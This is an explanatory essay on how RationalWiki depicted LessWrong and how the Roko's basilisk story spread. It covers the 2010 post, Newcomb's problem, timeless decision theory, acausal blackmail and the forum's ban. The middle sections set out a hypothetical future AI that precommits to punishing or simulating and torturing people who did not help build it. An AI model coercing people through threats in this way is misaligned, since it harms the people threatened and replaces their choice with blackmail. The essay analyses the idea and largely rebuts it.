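# RationalWiki's portrayal of LessWrong and the spread of the Roko's basilisk story

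## LessWrong, the Singularity Institute and RationalWiki

Roko's basilisk is the argument, posted by a user of the internet forum LessWrong in July 2010, that a future AI might punish people who had known of it but had not helped to create it. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, deleted the post and banned the subject. The best-known account of the affair came from RationalWiki, a volunteer-written website that criticises pseudoscience in a mocking tone. That account of one deleted post came to represent the whole LessWrong community and the people who first warned that advanced AI could be dangerous.

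### The institute and its forum

Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. Futurists used "singularity" for the moment when machines become able to improve their own intelligence and advance beyond human understanding. The institute first aimed to hasten that moment. Yudkowsky then came to think that an AI far more capable than people could destroy them without malice, because nobody had worked out how to give such a machine aims that humans could live with. By the mid-2000s the institute had turned to that problem. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

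LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about mistakes in reasoning. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the blog's main writers in November 2006. Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of essays there, many on cognitive biases and on Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief given new evidence. In February 2009 he moved the essays to LessWrong, a new site, where readers came to call them the Sequences, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog. Any registered user of LessWrong could publish posts, comment, and vote other people's contributions up or down. Yudkowsky, who ran the site, could also remove posts and comments.

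In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel in which Harry applies scientific reasoning to magic. Its chapters pointed readers to LessWrong, and a quarter of the 1,636 LessWrong readers surveyed in 2013 had found the site through the story. The bloggers and others who gathered around LessWrong came to call themselves the rationalist community.

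LessWrong and the Singularity Institute were separate, but they shared a founder, and the forum's readers were the institute's natural supporters. James Miller, an economist who has given money to the institute, later wrote approvingly that Yudkowsky started LessWrong to promote the art of rationality and also, in part, to persuade people to think harder about their charitable giving, in the hope that some of the money would reach the institute. A hostile reader could conclude that the forum was a way to recruit for the institute, and the close ties between the two explain why a dispute over moderation on one could so easily become a story about the other. But most discussion on LessWrong had nothing to do with the institute's research, and a reader could enjoy the essays on bias while thinking the worry about AI far-fetched.

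Few organisations worked on AI risk in 2010. The Singularity Institute had a handful of paid staff and relied on donations. Its nearest counterpart, the Future of Humanity Institute, founded at Oxford in 2005 by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also studied other threats to human survival. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a wide readership, did not come out until 2014, and OpenAI was founded in 2015. Anyone looking for people worried about AI in 2010 would mostly have found Yudkowsky, his colleagues and his readers. Anything that made LessWrong look foolish could therefore make concern about AI look foolish too. That would be hard to repeat now that large companies and governments employ people to work on AI risk.

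Roko was the screen name of a regular contributor to the forum that year. "Basilisk" refers to the legendary reptile that kills anyone who meets its gaze, because the argument, if it were sound, would threaten only those who had heard it.

### RationalWiki's origin and house style

RationalWiki grew out of a dispute on Conservapedia, a wiki that Andrew Schlafly, a conservative American lawyer, set up in November 2006 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he thought was biased towards liberals. Conservapedia's article on breast cancer linked the disease to abortion, and in April 2007 Peter Lipson, a doctor of internal medicine, tried to add evidence against the link. The site's administrators questioned his credentials, shut down the debate and blocked him. Lipson and several other contributors left Conservapedia and started RationalWiki, which opened to public editing on 22 May 2007. Its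 early activity included monitoring Conservapedia, and members admitted to the *Los Angeles Times* that June that they also vandalised it.

RationalWiki's founders disagreed with Schlafly about nearly everything except neutrality. Schlafly had said that no encyclopedia can be neutral and that its writers should take a point of view and disclose it. RationalWiki takes much the same position in the 2021 text of its page about itself, where its editors disclaim neutrality wherever the scientific consensus supports one side of a dispute. The page lists four purposes: refuting pseudoscience and the anti-science movement, documenting "the full range of crank ideas", exploring authoritarianism and fundamentalism, and criticising how the media handle all of these.

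RationalWiki encourages its editors to do original research and form opinions, which matters to anyone using it as a source on LessWrong. Wikipedia, by contrast, forbids original research and requires its editors to summarise what others have already published. A RationalWiki contributor could read a forum's threads, decide what they amounted to and publish the result years before any newspaper took an interest. That is closer to reporting or blogging than to encyclopedia writing. RationalWiki's editors say outright that they are not writing an encyclopedia, though the resulting page looks like an encyclopedia entry, down to the footnotes.

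The other rule is that articles should be fun to read and write, on the reasoning that volunteers will drift away from a site that bores them. The editors call the house style "SPOV", and RationalWiki records a running debate over whether this stands for "Scientific Point of View (plus snark)" or "Snarky Point of View (plus science)". Mockery is useful against a claim that the Earth is six thousand years old, where readers already know which side the evidence favours. It is riskier with an unfamiliar subject, because a reader who first meets an idea as a joke can't easily tell how much the joke has distorted it.

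RationalWiki's editors acknowledge a slant, and outside researchers have found it too. In 2023, Marie-Christin Krebs, Aileen Oeberst and Ina von der Beck compared the text of several wikis on controversial topics. They found that RationalWiki leaned liberal and Conservapedia conservative, and that both used more moral language than Wikipedia did. A slant does not necessarily make a site inaccurate, and the editors point to a "HIGH" mark for factual reporting from the ratings website Media Bias/Fact Check. But that mark covers the whole site, which has thousands of articles, mostly on creationists, quack medicine and conspiracy theories, so it does not show whether any one page is accurate.

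It is also hard to say who speaks for the wiki. RationalWiki's own answer to who runs the site is "Ultimately, nobody." Whoever does the work makes the decisions, and most long-standing users have administrator powers. Trent Toulouse, who at first ran the site from a server at home, set up a nonprofit company in 2010 to own it and pay its bills. The company has been called the RationalMedia Foundation since 2013. According to the foundation's *RMF's Role in RationalWiki* (2011), it manages servers, money and legal disputes over content, but has no editorial control, and nothing on the wiki is its official statement. So "RationalWiki claimed" is shorthand for a claim by the volunteers who had written the page by that date, and a later volunteer may have changed it.

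### Two kinds of rationalist

RationalWiki uses "rationalism" to mean a high regard for logic and empirical observation, and its opponents in practice are creationists, faith healers and similar groups. LessWrong's users meant a more inward and ambitious set of habits for correcting their own errors and acting more effectively, which they were prepared to follow to conclusions that most sceptics would find bizarre. RationalWiki's page calls its own title "somewhat unfortunate and ironic" because it seems to imply that anyone who disagrees is irrational. The page also singles out LessWrong's bloggers and commenters as people who find the wiki's style annoying, and reports that Yudkowsky once defended the wiki as a possible recruiting ground for serious rationalists while calling it mostly "clueless".

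David Gerard edited RationalWiki, later served as its system administrator, and was also an administrator of Wikipedia. He began commenting on LessWrong under his own name in October 2010, three months after Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post. His roles on all three sites have made him central to later arguments about how the basilisk story spread, including arguments over his editing of Wikipedia. In the LessWrong thread *rationalwikis take on lw*, Gerard came close to agreeing with Yudkowsky about RationalWiki's contributors. He told the forum's users that it was "really a skeptics' wiki", that sceptics need not be especially clued-up, and that the name skepticwiki.org was already taken when the site started. Another commenter thought the wiki did fairly well on pseudoscience and less well on general politics, and credited its editors with being open about their biases.

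These exchanges were fairly good-humoured. Some of the RationalWiki contributors who wrote about LessWrong had read a lot of it and had argued with its users there.

### RationalWiki's size and its position now

RationalWiki became large for a volunteer project. It reports about 32,000 visitors a day in November 2012, based on a remark by its server administrator, and 700 to 1,000 editors a month from 2013 on. It also estimates some four million visitors a month from the site's position in the Alexa ranking of web traffic. Even if no visitor ever came back, 32,000 a day makes just under a million a month, so either readership grew fourfold within a few years or the estimate is too high. The lower figure has the better source, and the editors themselves call the Alexa ranking only broadly accurate.

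Visitor numbers may matter less than the wiki's place in search results and its use by journalists. Andrea Ballatore, a lecturer at Birkbeck in London, found in 2015 that RationalWiki was the third most visible website in Bing's results on conspiracy theories, and the most visible of those that openly condemned them. Ballatore did not look at searches about AI. RationalWiki also lists more than fifty outlets that have quoted or cited it, from the *Washington Post* to local papers. Some mention it only in passing, while others rely on it. The list includes the online magazine *Slate*, for a July 2014 article about Roko's basilisk.

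The wiki is still online. In March 2026 it had more than 8,000 articles, up from 7,423 in 2021, and 314 active users, who had each made at least one edit or other action within the month. If the older count of monthly editors used a similar definition, the number has fallen by more than half. The RationalMedia Foundation remains a small charity. According to its *About* page, it is a New Mexico corporation with tax-exempt status, and the wiki's users elect its trustees every year. Its *Donate* page describes it as "100% user-supported" and asks readers for gifts of $5 or $20.

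RationalWiki's foundation is a charity that lives on small donations and cannot easily afford a lawsuit. In April 2025 several people who had articles about them on RationalWiki sued it for defamation, and there were fears that it would have to dissolve. It settled out of court within the month and agreed to delete the plaintiffs' articles. No judge decided whether the articles were false, and the deletions are poor evidence either way, because a small charity has reason to give up even a page it could have defended. The foundation disclaims editorial control, but it owns the site and had to answer the lawsuit over what the volunteers had written.

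### The Streisand effect and citogenesis

Accounts of the basilisk often use two terms that describe how something minor on the internet becomes prominent.

The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to suppress information draws more attention to it. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer over an aerial picture of her Malibu house, one of some 12,000 he had taken to document erosion along the Californian coast. Before the lawsuit, people had downloaded the picture six times, including two downloads by Streisand's lawyers. In the month after the news broke, more than 420,000 people visited the website that hosted it.

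Citogenesis is the process by which a weakly sourced claim on a wiki is repeated in print, and the printed version is then used to confirm the claim. Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic *xkcd*, coined the word in 2011. In 2008, an American student had added a joke to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, saying that it was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". British newspapers and a book from a university press repeated the name, and Wikipedia's article eventually cited one of the newspapers as its source. Citogenesis can also involve two wikis, when a magazine repeats a claim from one and the other cites the magazine.

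Each term makes a claim about causes, which people often don't support with evidence. Streisand's case is unusually clear because someone had counted the downloads before and after her lawsuit. Where no such count exists, a suppressed item may have become famous for other reasons, for instance because it was a good story or because one energetic person kept retelling it. To show citogenesis, one needs to know when the claim first appeared on the wiki, when it first appeared in print, and whether the journalist had any other source. An article isn't an example of citogenesis when the reporter started from a wiki page but then read the original thread or called the people in it, even if the article repeats much of what the wiki's editors wrote.

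## What Roko posted in July 2010 and why it was deleted

Roko published the argument on 23 July 2010 in a LessWrong post titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Roko had described the burden the day before in "Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden", a post about what generous people lose by giving. Roko wrote that markets pay people for producing what others want, but nobody pays a donor. The benefits of a gift to an effective charity spread thinly over billions of strangers, who ignore the giver, while friends and family lose out and may retaliate. Roko thought that most people involved in futurism had felt this. Roko added that believing the world was in grave danger, and that only a select few understood it, made one feel like a cult member. In the second post, Roko proposed a way for such people to escape this burden, and brought up the threat from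 a future AI while doing so.

Yudkowsky deleted the second post from LessWrong within hours, but copies survived. RationalWiki hosted one, which the anthropologist Beth Singler cited in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018) as her source for the post's text. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, whose editors treat the affair with scorn, quotes the central paragraph. So does a page on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for AI researchers, whose contributors defend LessWrong's users. The two quotations match wherever they overlap, so there is little reason to doubt the wording.

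### The threat and its premises

In that paragraph Roko imagined that the singularity goes well and a single benevolent AI takes charge of the world. The AI might still "have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about threats to human survival and gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. To precommit is to commit to an action in advance so that others can count on it. People would give more to avoid punishment, which would raise the chance of a good outcome. Those who had ignored the problem would live in "fun and plenty", while perhaps the less generous half of those who had tried to help would live in hell. Donors who gave more because they feared this would become even more likely to be punished. Roko called the arrangement unjust, but "oh-so-very utilitarian".

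In this wording, the people at risk of punishment were donors who knew about threats to human survival. Knowing about the punishment made their position worse, but they were at risk even without that knowledge. Later versions usually extend the risk to anyone who knows about the future AI, and so to anyone who hears the story.

Roko was writing about the kind of AI that Yudkowsky hoped somebody would build. In 2004 Yudkowsky had proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), meaning what people would want if they knew more and thought better. This was meant to give the machine human aims while leaving room for moral progress. Roko worried that such a machine might do something horrible for good reasons. In setting out the reasoning, RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* notes that more than 150,000 people die every day. An AI able to prevent those deaths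 would save more people the sooner it existed. If threatening some donors led to it being built sooner, simply adding up the harms and benefits might favour the threats.

A threat from the future also requires the AI and the person to predict each other accurately. The AI would have to work out, perhaps centuries later, what the person had known and given, and how they would have responded to the prospect of punishment. The person would have to know enough about the AI to be confident that it would punish. RationalWiki's editors doubt that the AI could make its prediction, since the information needed to reconstruct someone long dead would no longer exist. Yudkowsky's later objections focused on the person's knowledge of the AI.

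### Newcomb's problem and timeless decision theory

Even with perfect prediction, it is hard to see why an AI would punish people for choices it can no longer affect. Roko's answer relied on a theory that Yudkowsky had developed for Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960.

A being called Omega, which predicts people's choices almost perfectly, presents a player with two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Omega has already filled the boxes, and it put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the player would take only that box.

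The argument for taking both boxes is that Omega has already acted, so taking both yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever that box contains. The argument for taking one box is that people who do so nearly always get rich. If Omega predicts correctly 99 times in 100, players who take only the opaque box average $990,000, and players who take both average $11,000. Taking one box gives the higher average as long as Omega is right more than 50.05% of the time.

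Causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, ranks actions by what they cause. It recommends taking both boxes, because the player's choice can't change what Omega did earlier. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) recommends taking only the opaque box. An agent who follows TDT chooses as if its choice settles the output of every accurate copy or prediction of its reasoning. Omega's prediction is one of those outputs, so deciding to take one box settles that Omega predicted one box. In 2010 the theory was still a sketch. Yudkowsky wrote a 120-page paper about it but put off the formal statement, as RationalWiki's editors point out.

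TDT also lets agents cooperate without communicating. Contributors to the Alignment Forum illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Someone playing against an exact copy of themselves knows that both will make the same move, so they will each get either $10 or $1. Causal decision theory still recommends defecting, because it treats the copy's move as independent. TDT recommends cooperating, even if the copies are far apart in space or time.

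Roko replaced the cooperation with a threat. Suppose Alice lives now, Bob will exist later, and Alice knows exactly how Bob will reason. Bob will do things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Alice can foresee this, so the threat can influence her before Bob exists. Yudkowsky's readers called this acausal blackmail, a threat that works only because the victim predicts it, without any communication between the two sides. If Bob followed causal decision theory, Alice could foresee that he wouldn't bother to punish her after she had made her choice. If he followed TDT, he might punish her, because he would treat his decision and Alice's accurate prediction of it as a single thing.

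Acausal blackmail was already a topic on LessWrong. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* says that Stuart Armstrong introduced it there in March 2010, as a consequence of TDT that Yudkowsky had described at a Singularity Institute workshop. It also says, without giving a source, that people at the institute were discussing something like the basilisk by July. Roko did write that one person there had already had nightmares about it.

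### Simulated copies and the lottery ticket

An AI created after a donor's death could not punish the donor directly. In the RationalWiki editors' paraphrase, Roko suggested that it might simulate the donor, first to predict the donor's behaviour and then to punish the simulation for it. This frightens only people who think of such a copy as themselves. Yudkowsky had argued in LessWrong's founding essays that a person is a pattern of information and that no one instance of the pattern is the original. A reader who regards the copy as a stranger might pity it but would have no selfish reason to donate, and an AI that foresaw this would gain nothing by punishing the copy. The central paragraph doesn't mention copies, and the premise matters less for young donors because they could be punished in person if they lived to see the singularity.

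The lottery scheme gave the post its title. Yudkowsky favours the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every physically possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. Roko proposed that a worried donor resolve to give all lottery winnings to AI research and then buy a ticket. In some branch a version of the donor wins and hands over the money, which Roko argued would fulfil the donor's side of the bargain for the price of a ticket. A commenter asked whether Roko was really doing this, and Roko answered "sure".

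The bargain is strange from the AI's side. Lotteries pay out less than they take in, so the average donation across all the branches is smaller than the price of the ticket. An AI that wanted people to spend more on creating it would do better if they donated the ticket money directly. The scheme works only if the AI accepts a sincere resolution to donate instead of the money itself.

### Why refusing removes the motive

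Yudkowsky and other commenters had a simpler way out, which was to ignore the threat. An example with invented numbers shows why this might work. Suppose that a threat raises the chance that someone helps by 0.05, that help is worth 100 to the AI, and that punishing costs it 1. The AI's expected gain from being the sort of AI that punishes is

0.05 × 100 − 1 = 4.

Now suppose that people ignore threats. The chance of help doesn't rise at all, and the result is

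0 × 100 − 1 = −1.

An AI loses nothing by leaving people alone, so if it foresaw that they would refuse its demands, it would not threaten them. In his comment on Roko's post, Yudkowsky described an "obvious equilibrium" of accepting every acausal deal that benefits both sides and ignoring all acausal blackmail.

He and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, later built the same reasoning into a successor to TDT. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes an agent, Fiona, whom a blackmailer might try to extort for $1,000. Fiona considers what would happen if her way of deciding led her to refuse, and concludes that she would never have received the blackmail letter, because a blackmailer who can foresee her refusal leaves her alone. If her reasoning led her to pay, she would be a tempting target and would lose more overall. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), by Soares and Benja Fallenstein,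 considers blackmailers who predict an agent's behaviour from its original source code. The agent would do well to commit to refusing, but causal decision theory doesn't recommend this, because rewriting itself today can't causally affect a prediction based on the old code.

These results assume a blackmailer who predicts well, and the numerical example leaves out much else, including time. Once the AI exists, people have already helped or failed to help, so punishing them would only leave the AI worse off by 1. Many commenters in 2010 therefore objected that the AI would have no reason to waste resources on punishment. This objection is weaker than it looks, because an agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem might carry out a threat for similar reasons. Yudkowsky conceded this on Reddit in 2014, in remarks that contributors to the Alignment Forum quote at length.

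He thought a more serious obstacle was that the AI would gain more by bluffing than by punishing. If people believed the threat, the AI would gain 5 by never carrying it out, instead of 4. A person therefore has reason to fear the threat only if they can tell a sincere AI from a bluffing one, which would take very detailed knowledge of how it reasons. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried.

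The example also assumes that everyone responds to threats in the same way. Suppose that only some people give in and the AI can't tell which. With the same numbers, it would break even by threatening everybody if one person in five was susceptible, so people who refused could suffer because others gave in. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* makes the fair reply that an AI that can't predict whether someone will refuse doesn't have the accurate simulation of that person that the argument requires.

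The cost of 1 also leaves out the suffering of the person the AI punishes. An AI acting on human values would presumably count it, and at any cost above 5 the threat is a net loss even against people who give in. Yudkowsky made the same point without numbers when he denied that an AI that used torture and blackmail could be friendly or utilitarian. Threats may also backfire. A commenter told Roko that this one would send a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, which would make the example's 0.05 negative.

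Finally, the example considers only one possible AI. Yudkowsky observed in the original thread that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI with the opposite aims. When another commenter put the probability of Roko's AI below one in a billion, Roko replied that even that chance could matter with 10<sup>50</sup> lives at stake. But the same reasoning would also apply to the opposing AI, and nobody knew which was more likely. According to RationalWiki's editors, Roko accepted a version of this objection in 2020 and compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager. The wager holds that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, and the usual reply is that there are many possible gods.

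None of this proves that an ideal agent would refuse all blackmail. Yudkowsky acknowledged in his comment that he didn't yet have a proof, and contributors to the Alignment Forum wrote some years later that nobody had formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail. The case against the basilisk doesn't need such a proof, because even if some agents can be blackmailed in principle, humans lack the knowledge the basilisk requires.

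### What Roko wanted done

Roko concluded that the proposed AI needed a different design. Replying to the commenter who mentioned pitchforks, Roko claimed to be "on the side of the mob" and suggested replacing CEV with something that "can't use negative incentives" on people who work to reduce existential risk. Contributors to the Alignment Forum state the conclusion more strongly, as an argument against ever building a powerful AI that optimises for CEV in a utilitarian way. In either version, Roko was criticising Yudkowsky's plan, but RationalWiki's editors came to present the argument as a reason to fund such plans.

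That confusion is understandable, because Roko told designers to remove the threat but also told donors how to satisfy it cheaply in the meantime. A reader who saw only the central paragraph and the lottery scheme could easily mistake the post for a demand for donations.

### The comment and the deletion

Yudkowsky's reply in the thread began by quoting Roko's remark about the person with nightmares. He wrote that he didn't usually talk like this but would make an exception, and continued with "Listen to me very closely, you idiot" and a passage partly in capital letters. People must not think in enough detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, he wrote, because only that could give the superintelligences a motive. He said he was banning the post to spare people nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a reason to carry out their threats against anyone who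 had thought about them closely enough. He doubted that anybody foolish enough to think about them that closely knew the necessary detail, and he wasn't sure that he knew it himself.

He also expected bystanders to find the capitals odd, so he explained that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things". He complained that people clever enough to have a dangerous thought were not clever enough to keep quiet about it.

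According to *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky deleted the post and all the discussion under it within four hours. He wrote in a replacement notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He said this would justify removing it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". He told users to stop discussing the topic and warned that he would remove further comments on it.

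The notice mentions readers in the plural but gives no figure for how many were frightened. The one case Roko described was of somebody who had worried about the idea before the post appeared, so it can't show how the post affected people who read it.

### Yudkowsky's explanation in 2014

Four years later, Yudkowsky explained his reasons more fully on Reddit. He wrote that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko out of shock and indignation, because Roko thought the idea might cause future AIs to torture people who had heard it and had promptly put it on the public internet. Yudkowsky said he had never believed that an AI built on CEV would behave that way. He had found that part so obviously wrong that he skipped over it and thought about the whole class of similar ideas, some variant of which might work.

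He therefore treated the post as a possible information hazard, meaning information that can harm people who learn it or enable them to harm others. He thought nobody could benefit from reading the post, so even an unlikely harm was reason enough to delete it. He compared posting it to the behaviour of the villains in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", who paint mind-destroying images on walls. A LessWrong user had mentioned the story in a comment on the original post. Langford called the images basilisks, but people on LessWrong spoke of "the Forbidden Post" for some months, until a user called cousin_it used the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011.

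Yudkowsky's two accounts partly agree. In 2010 he had already written that he hoped the argument was false, that people should ignore acausal blackmail, and that probably nobody knew enough to be in danger. But neither the comment nor the notice said that Roko's scenario was obviously wrong, or that the real concern was some undiscovered variant. Readers saw only the warning that thinking about AIs that blackmail people might give those AIs a motive to do so. A reader in 2010 could reasonably conclude that Yudkowsky saw a real danger, but had no grounds to conclude that he, let alone LessWrong's users, agreed with Roko about CEV.

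In 2014 Yudkowsky admitted part of this, saying he had also erred by not making clear that his anger didn't mean he agreed with the argument. By then he was defending himself against several years of ridicule, and nobody else can check what he was thinking in July 2010. His later account is plausible, and it explains why he would delete an argument he thought he could answer. His claim that the post had no possible benefit is less convincing. Roko had pointed to what might be a flaw in the institute's main proposal for a safe AI, and anyone working on that proposal had reason to want to hear about it. RationalWiki reports that Yudkowsky has also called removing the post "a huge mistake".

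### Five years of the ban

Roko left LessWrong after the deletion. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* says that Roko deleted all of the posts and comments under that name, though the text of *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* is still online. Roko returned briefly in December 2010 and wished never to have come across the link that led to transhumanism and the singularity. Roko wrote that ideas from LessWrong had made it possible to do oneself great potential harm through a moment's carelessness, and put the probability of that harm at something like 1 in 500. The comment shows that Roko, at least, still took the danger seriously months after writing the post.

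That same month, one user protested the ban by threatening to email right-wing bloggers whenever a moderator censored a post, hoping to make harmful regulation slightly more likely and so increase the risk of a catastrophe. Users took the threat seriously, but Yudkowsky didn't give in. Others asked whether the site should have a public censorship policy, or discussed the basilisk without naming it.

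Moderators enforced the rule unevenly. They let some allusions and some discussion of press coverage stand, but at other times they went through old threads and left rows of "comment deleted" behind. According to RationalWiki's editors, much of what they removed was arguments against the basilisk. Yudkowsky had also deleted the many counterarguments in the original thread. As a result, the anxious readers the rule was meant to protect had trouble finding reasons not to worry.

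About two and a half years after the post, Yudkowsky opened an uncensored thread on Reddit and discussed the basilisk there himself. LessWrong's ban on the subject lasted until October 2015, when the site also published a post and a wiki page about the affair. Moderators could still delete discussions of the basilisk that they thought particularly poor.

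## How RationalWiki described LessWrong and the Singularity Institute

A RationalWiki editor started the site's article on LessWrong in May 2010, two months before Roko's post. The editor later recalled, in the comments on the LessWrong joke thread *Eliezer Yudkowsky Facts*, that the forum had at first seemed "weird and unsettling rather than awesome". By then the editor was also posting on LessWrong.

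### The article from 2010 to 2021

An early version of RationalWiki's article on LessWrong, from about 2010, was largely complimentary. The blogger tracingwoodgrains, who warns readers at the start of not being a disinterested observer, quotes it in a long history of David Gerard's editing. Under "The good", the wiki's editors wrote that most of LessWrong's articles were very interesting and that Yudkowsky was "smart and clueful". Their complaint under "The bad" was "The personality cult of Eliezer Yudkowsky". tracingwoodgrains credits the article to Gerard, but the editor who started it, who was in a better position to know, credited Gerard and others with improving it afterwards.

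The article had become harsher by the second half of 2010, when LessWrong user XiXiDu copied several passages into the joke thread and complained that the article had turned "awful". According to those passages, LessWrong expected members to accept the "singularitarian/transhumanist/cryonics bundle", meaning belief in the singularity, in using technology to overcome human limits, and in freezing the dead so that future doctors might revive them. The editors doubted that Descartes, Spinoza or Leibniz "would have lasted a day" before the forum's users voted them down. They also wrote that some members believed in something like a hell for people who got AI wrong.

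A March 2021 copy of RationalWiki's article *LessWrong* no longer has the bundle or the joke about Descartes. Its editors sort LessWrong's content under "The good", "The meh" and "The bad", then add a long section of criticism. They say LessWrong looks less like a cult than it did, but they have added material on neoreactionaries and call the basilisk the most prominent criticism of the site. The introduction keeps some of the old praise, describing LessWrong at its best as "articulate, innovative, and thoughtful".

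Gerard's opinion of LessWrong fell over the same years. Early on, tracingwoodgrains quotes him as telling RationalWiki's readers that it was the wiki's "teetotalling and disapproving older brother". By early 2014 he found quite a lot of it "utterly offputting and repellent". He was one of the article's main editors, so his disillusionment probably helped change it. But anyone could edit the page, and the 2021 copy puts compliments so close to insults that it reads like the work of several people who never agreed on a verdict.

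Gerard did not expect the article to matter much. In an early comment on LessWrong, he called RationalWiki "a silly wiki of no import in the wider world" and said that it was mostly read by its writers. He called those writers, including himself, eloquent idiots who wrote for their own amusement. He thought LessWrong's users had noticed the wiki only because hardly anyone else had written about them. That was a good reason for them not to take it too seriously, but it also meant that a stranger wanting an outside opinion of LessWrong had very little else to read.

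### Borrowed ideas and invented words

The editors of the 2021 copy write that "the good bits are not original and the original bits are not good", adapting an old insult usually credited to Samuel Johnson. The good bits are the essays on cognitive bias, which the editors say Yudkowsky took "idea-for-idea" from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman without acknowledgement. They suggest reading Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* instead.

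Yudkowsky was popularising other people's research, but he did acknowledge it. His essays on anchoring and on the conjunction fallacy name Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky. Kahneman's book came out in 2011, two years after Yudkowsky had finished most of the Sequences, so the first readers could not have chosen it instead. "Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia", a LessWrong post that the editors themselves cite, makes the fairer complaint that the essays have too few references for readers to see how closely they follow earlier academic work.

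Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had read most of the Sequences when he assessed the Singularity Institute in May 2012. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) wrote that he enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. However, he suspected that admirers credited Yudkowsky with superior rationality without checking how much of the content was new or useful. He noted that someone can write sensible essays about basketball without being good at playing it.

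The science journalist John Horgan, an outside sceptic, came close to reversing RationalWiki's verdict. In his introduction to an interview in Scientific American, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he found Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines preposterous and detected "the arrogance of the autodidact", but also called him "a stubbornly original theorist of intelligence". Horgan's judgement and RationalWiki's are compatible if Yudkowsky's essays on bias are mostly borrowed and his work on AI is mostly his own.

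The editors base their claim that the original bits are not good mainly on the essays about quantum physics, which supposedly make "actual physicists throw things at walls", but they name no such physicist. They give one example of an error, in a footnote about Yudkowsky's claim that swapping two particles of the same kind changes nothing. They write that this is true only of the particles called bosons, because two identical particles of the other class, fermions, cannot exist. The footnote is wrong, because electrons are fermions and the universe is full of identical ones. The exclusion principle forbids two of them from being in the same state, and swapping two electrons changes only the sign of their wave function, which leaves every prediction the same.

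The editors have a stronger case when they object that Yudkowsky presents the many-worlds interpretation as settled. He once listed it with atheism among his three "slam-dunks", though physicists remain divided. In 2010, earlier editors had instead objected that many-worlds made no testable predictions different from those of the rival Copenhagen interpretation. That objection applies equally to Copenhagen, so the later criticism is better.

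The complaint about jargon overlaps with the one about originality. The editors argue that LessWrong's users ignored existing philosophy and then had to invent new words for old ideas. Their examples are "the fallacy of gray" for the continuum fallacy and "requiredism" for compatibilism, the view that free will can exist in a world where earlier events determine later ones. Requiredism is a stronger claim than compatibilism, because Yudkowsky argued that free will needs such a world. Philosophers had already defended that claim too, so requiredism is still an example of the habit the editors describe, though an imperfect one.

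They also praise some of LessWrong's terms, such as "ugh field", for the distaste people feel when they approach a difficult decision. A new word is useful if it names something that had no convenient name. The way the jargon sounds to outsiders is harder to defend. In the comments on *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls*, a 2017 defence of the rationalist community by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, one reader called "The Sequences" a neutral title for essays arranged in order. Ilya Shpitser, a more critical commenter, answered that telling people to "read The Sequences" doesn't sound neutral to outsiders.

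### Deference to Yudkowsky

The 2021 copy of *LessWrong* reports accusations of a personality cult without naming an accuser. Its footnotes cite an essay on LessWrong by Yudkowsky, about how every cause tends to turn into a cult, and LessWrong threads in which users worried about the label. Some users had begun writing "phyg" ("cult" with each letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet) because search engines had started to suggest "cult" alongside the site's name. In the thread *Cult impressions of Less Wrong/SI*, one exasperated user complained that people were treating Yudkowsky's warnings against cults as evidence of one. The warnings are not evidence of a cult, but they also don't show that his readers heeded them.

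RationalWiki's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, also in a copy from March 2021, cites the joke thread as evidence of "a little eeny weeny tiny bit of a personality cult". The thread adapts popular jokes about how tough the actor Chuck Norris is, so that Yudkowsky wins arguments with the universe and escapes from locked boxes. People make such jokes to show admiration for someone, and also to tease him and themselves. Yudkowsky complained in the thread that somebody at RationalWiki had mistaken a doctored picture of one of his slides for a real one. The editor who had started the LessWrong article called it "an honest mistake" and confirmed Gerard's guess that the remark had been about the original picture.

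Karnofsky gives the charge better support. He thought the institute's staff and supporters credited themselves with special insight into rationality but had no achievements to show for it. When others rejected their arguments, he wrote, they often seemed to blame those people's inferior rationality instead of re-examining the arguments. Shpitser said more bluntly in 2017 that Yudkowsky wanted to be the pope and the community wanted to let him. Another commenter replied that this would have been much more accurate in about 2010 to 2012.

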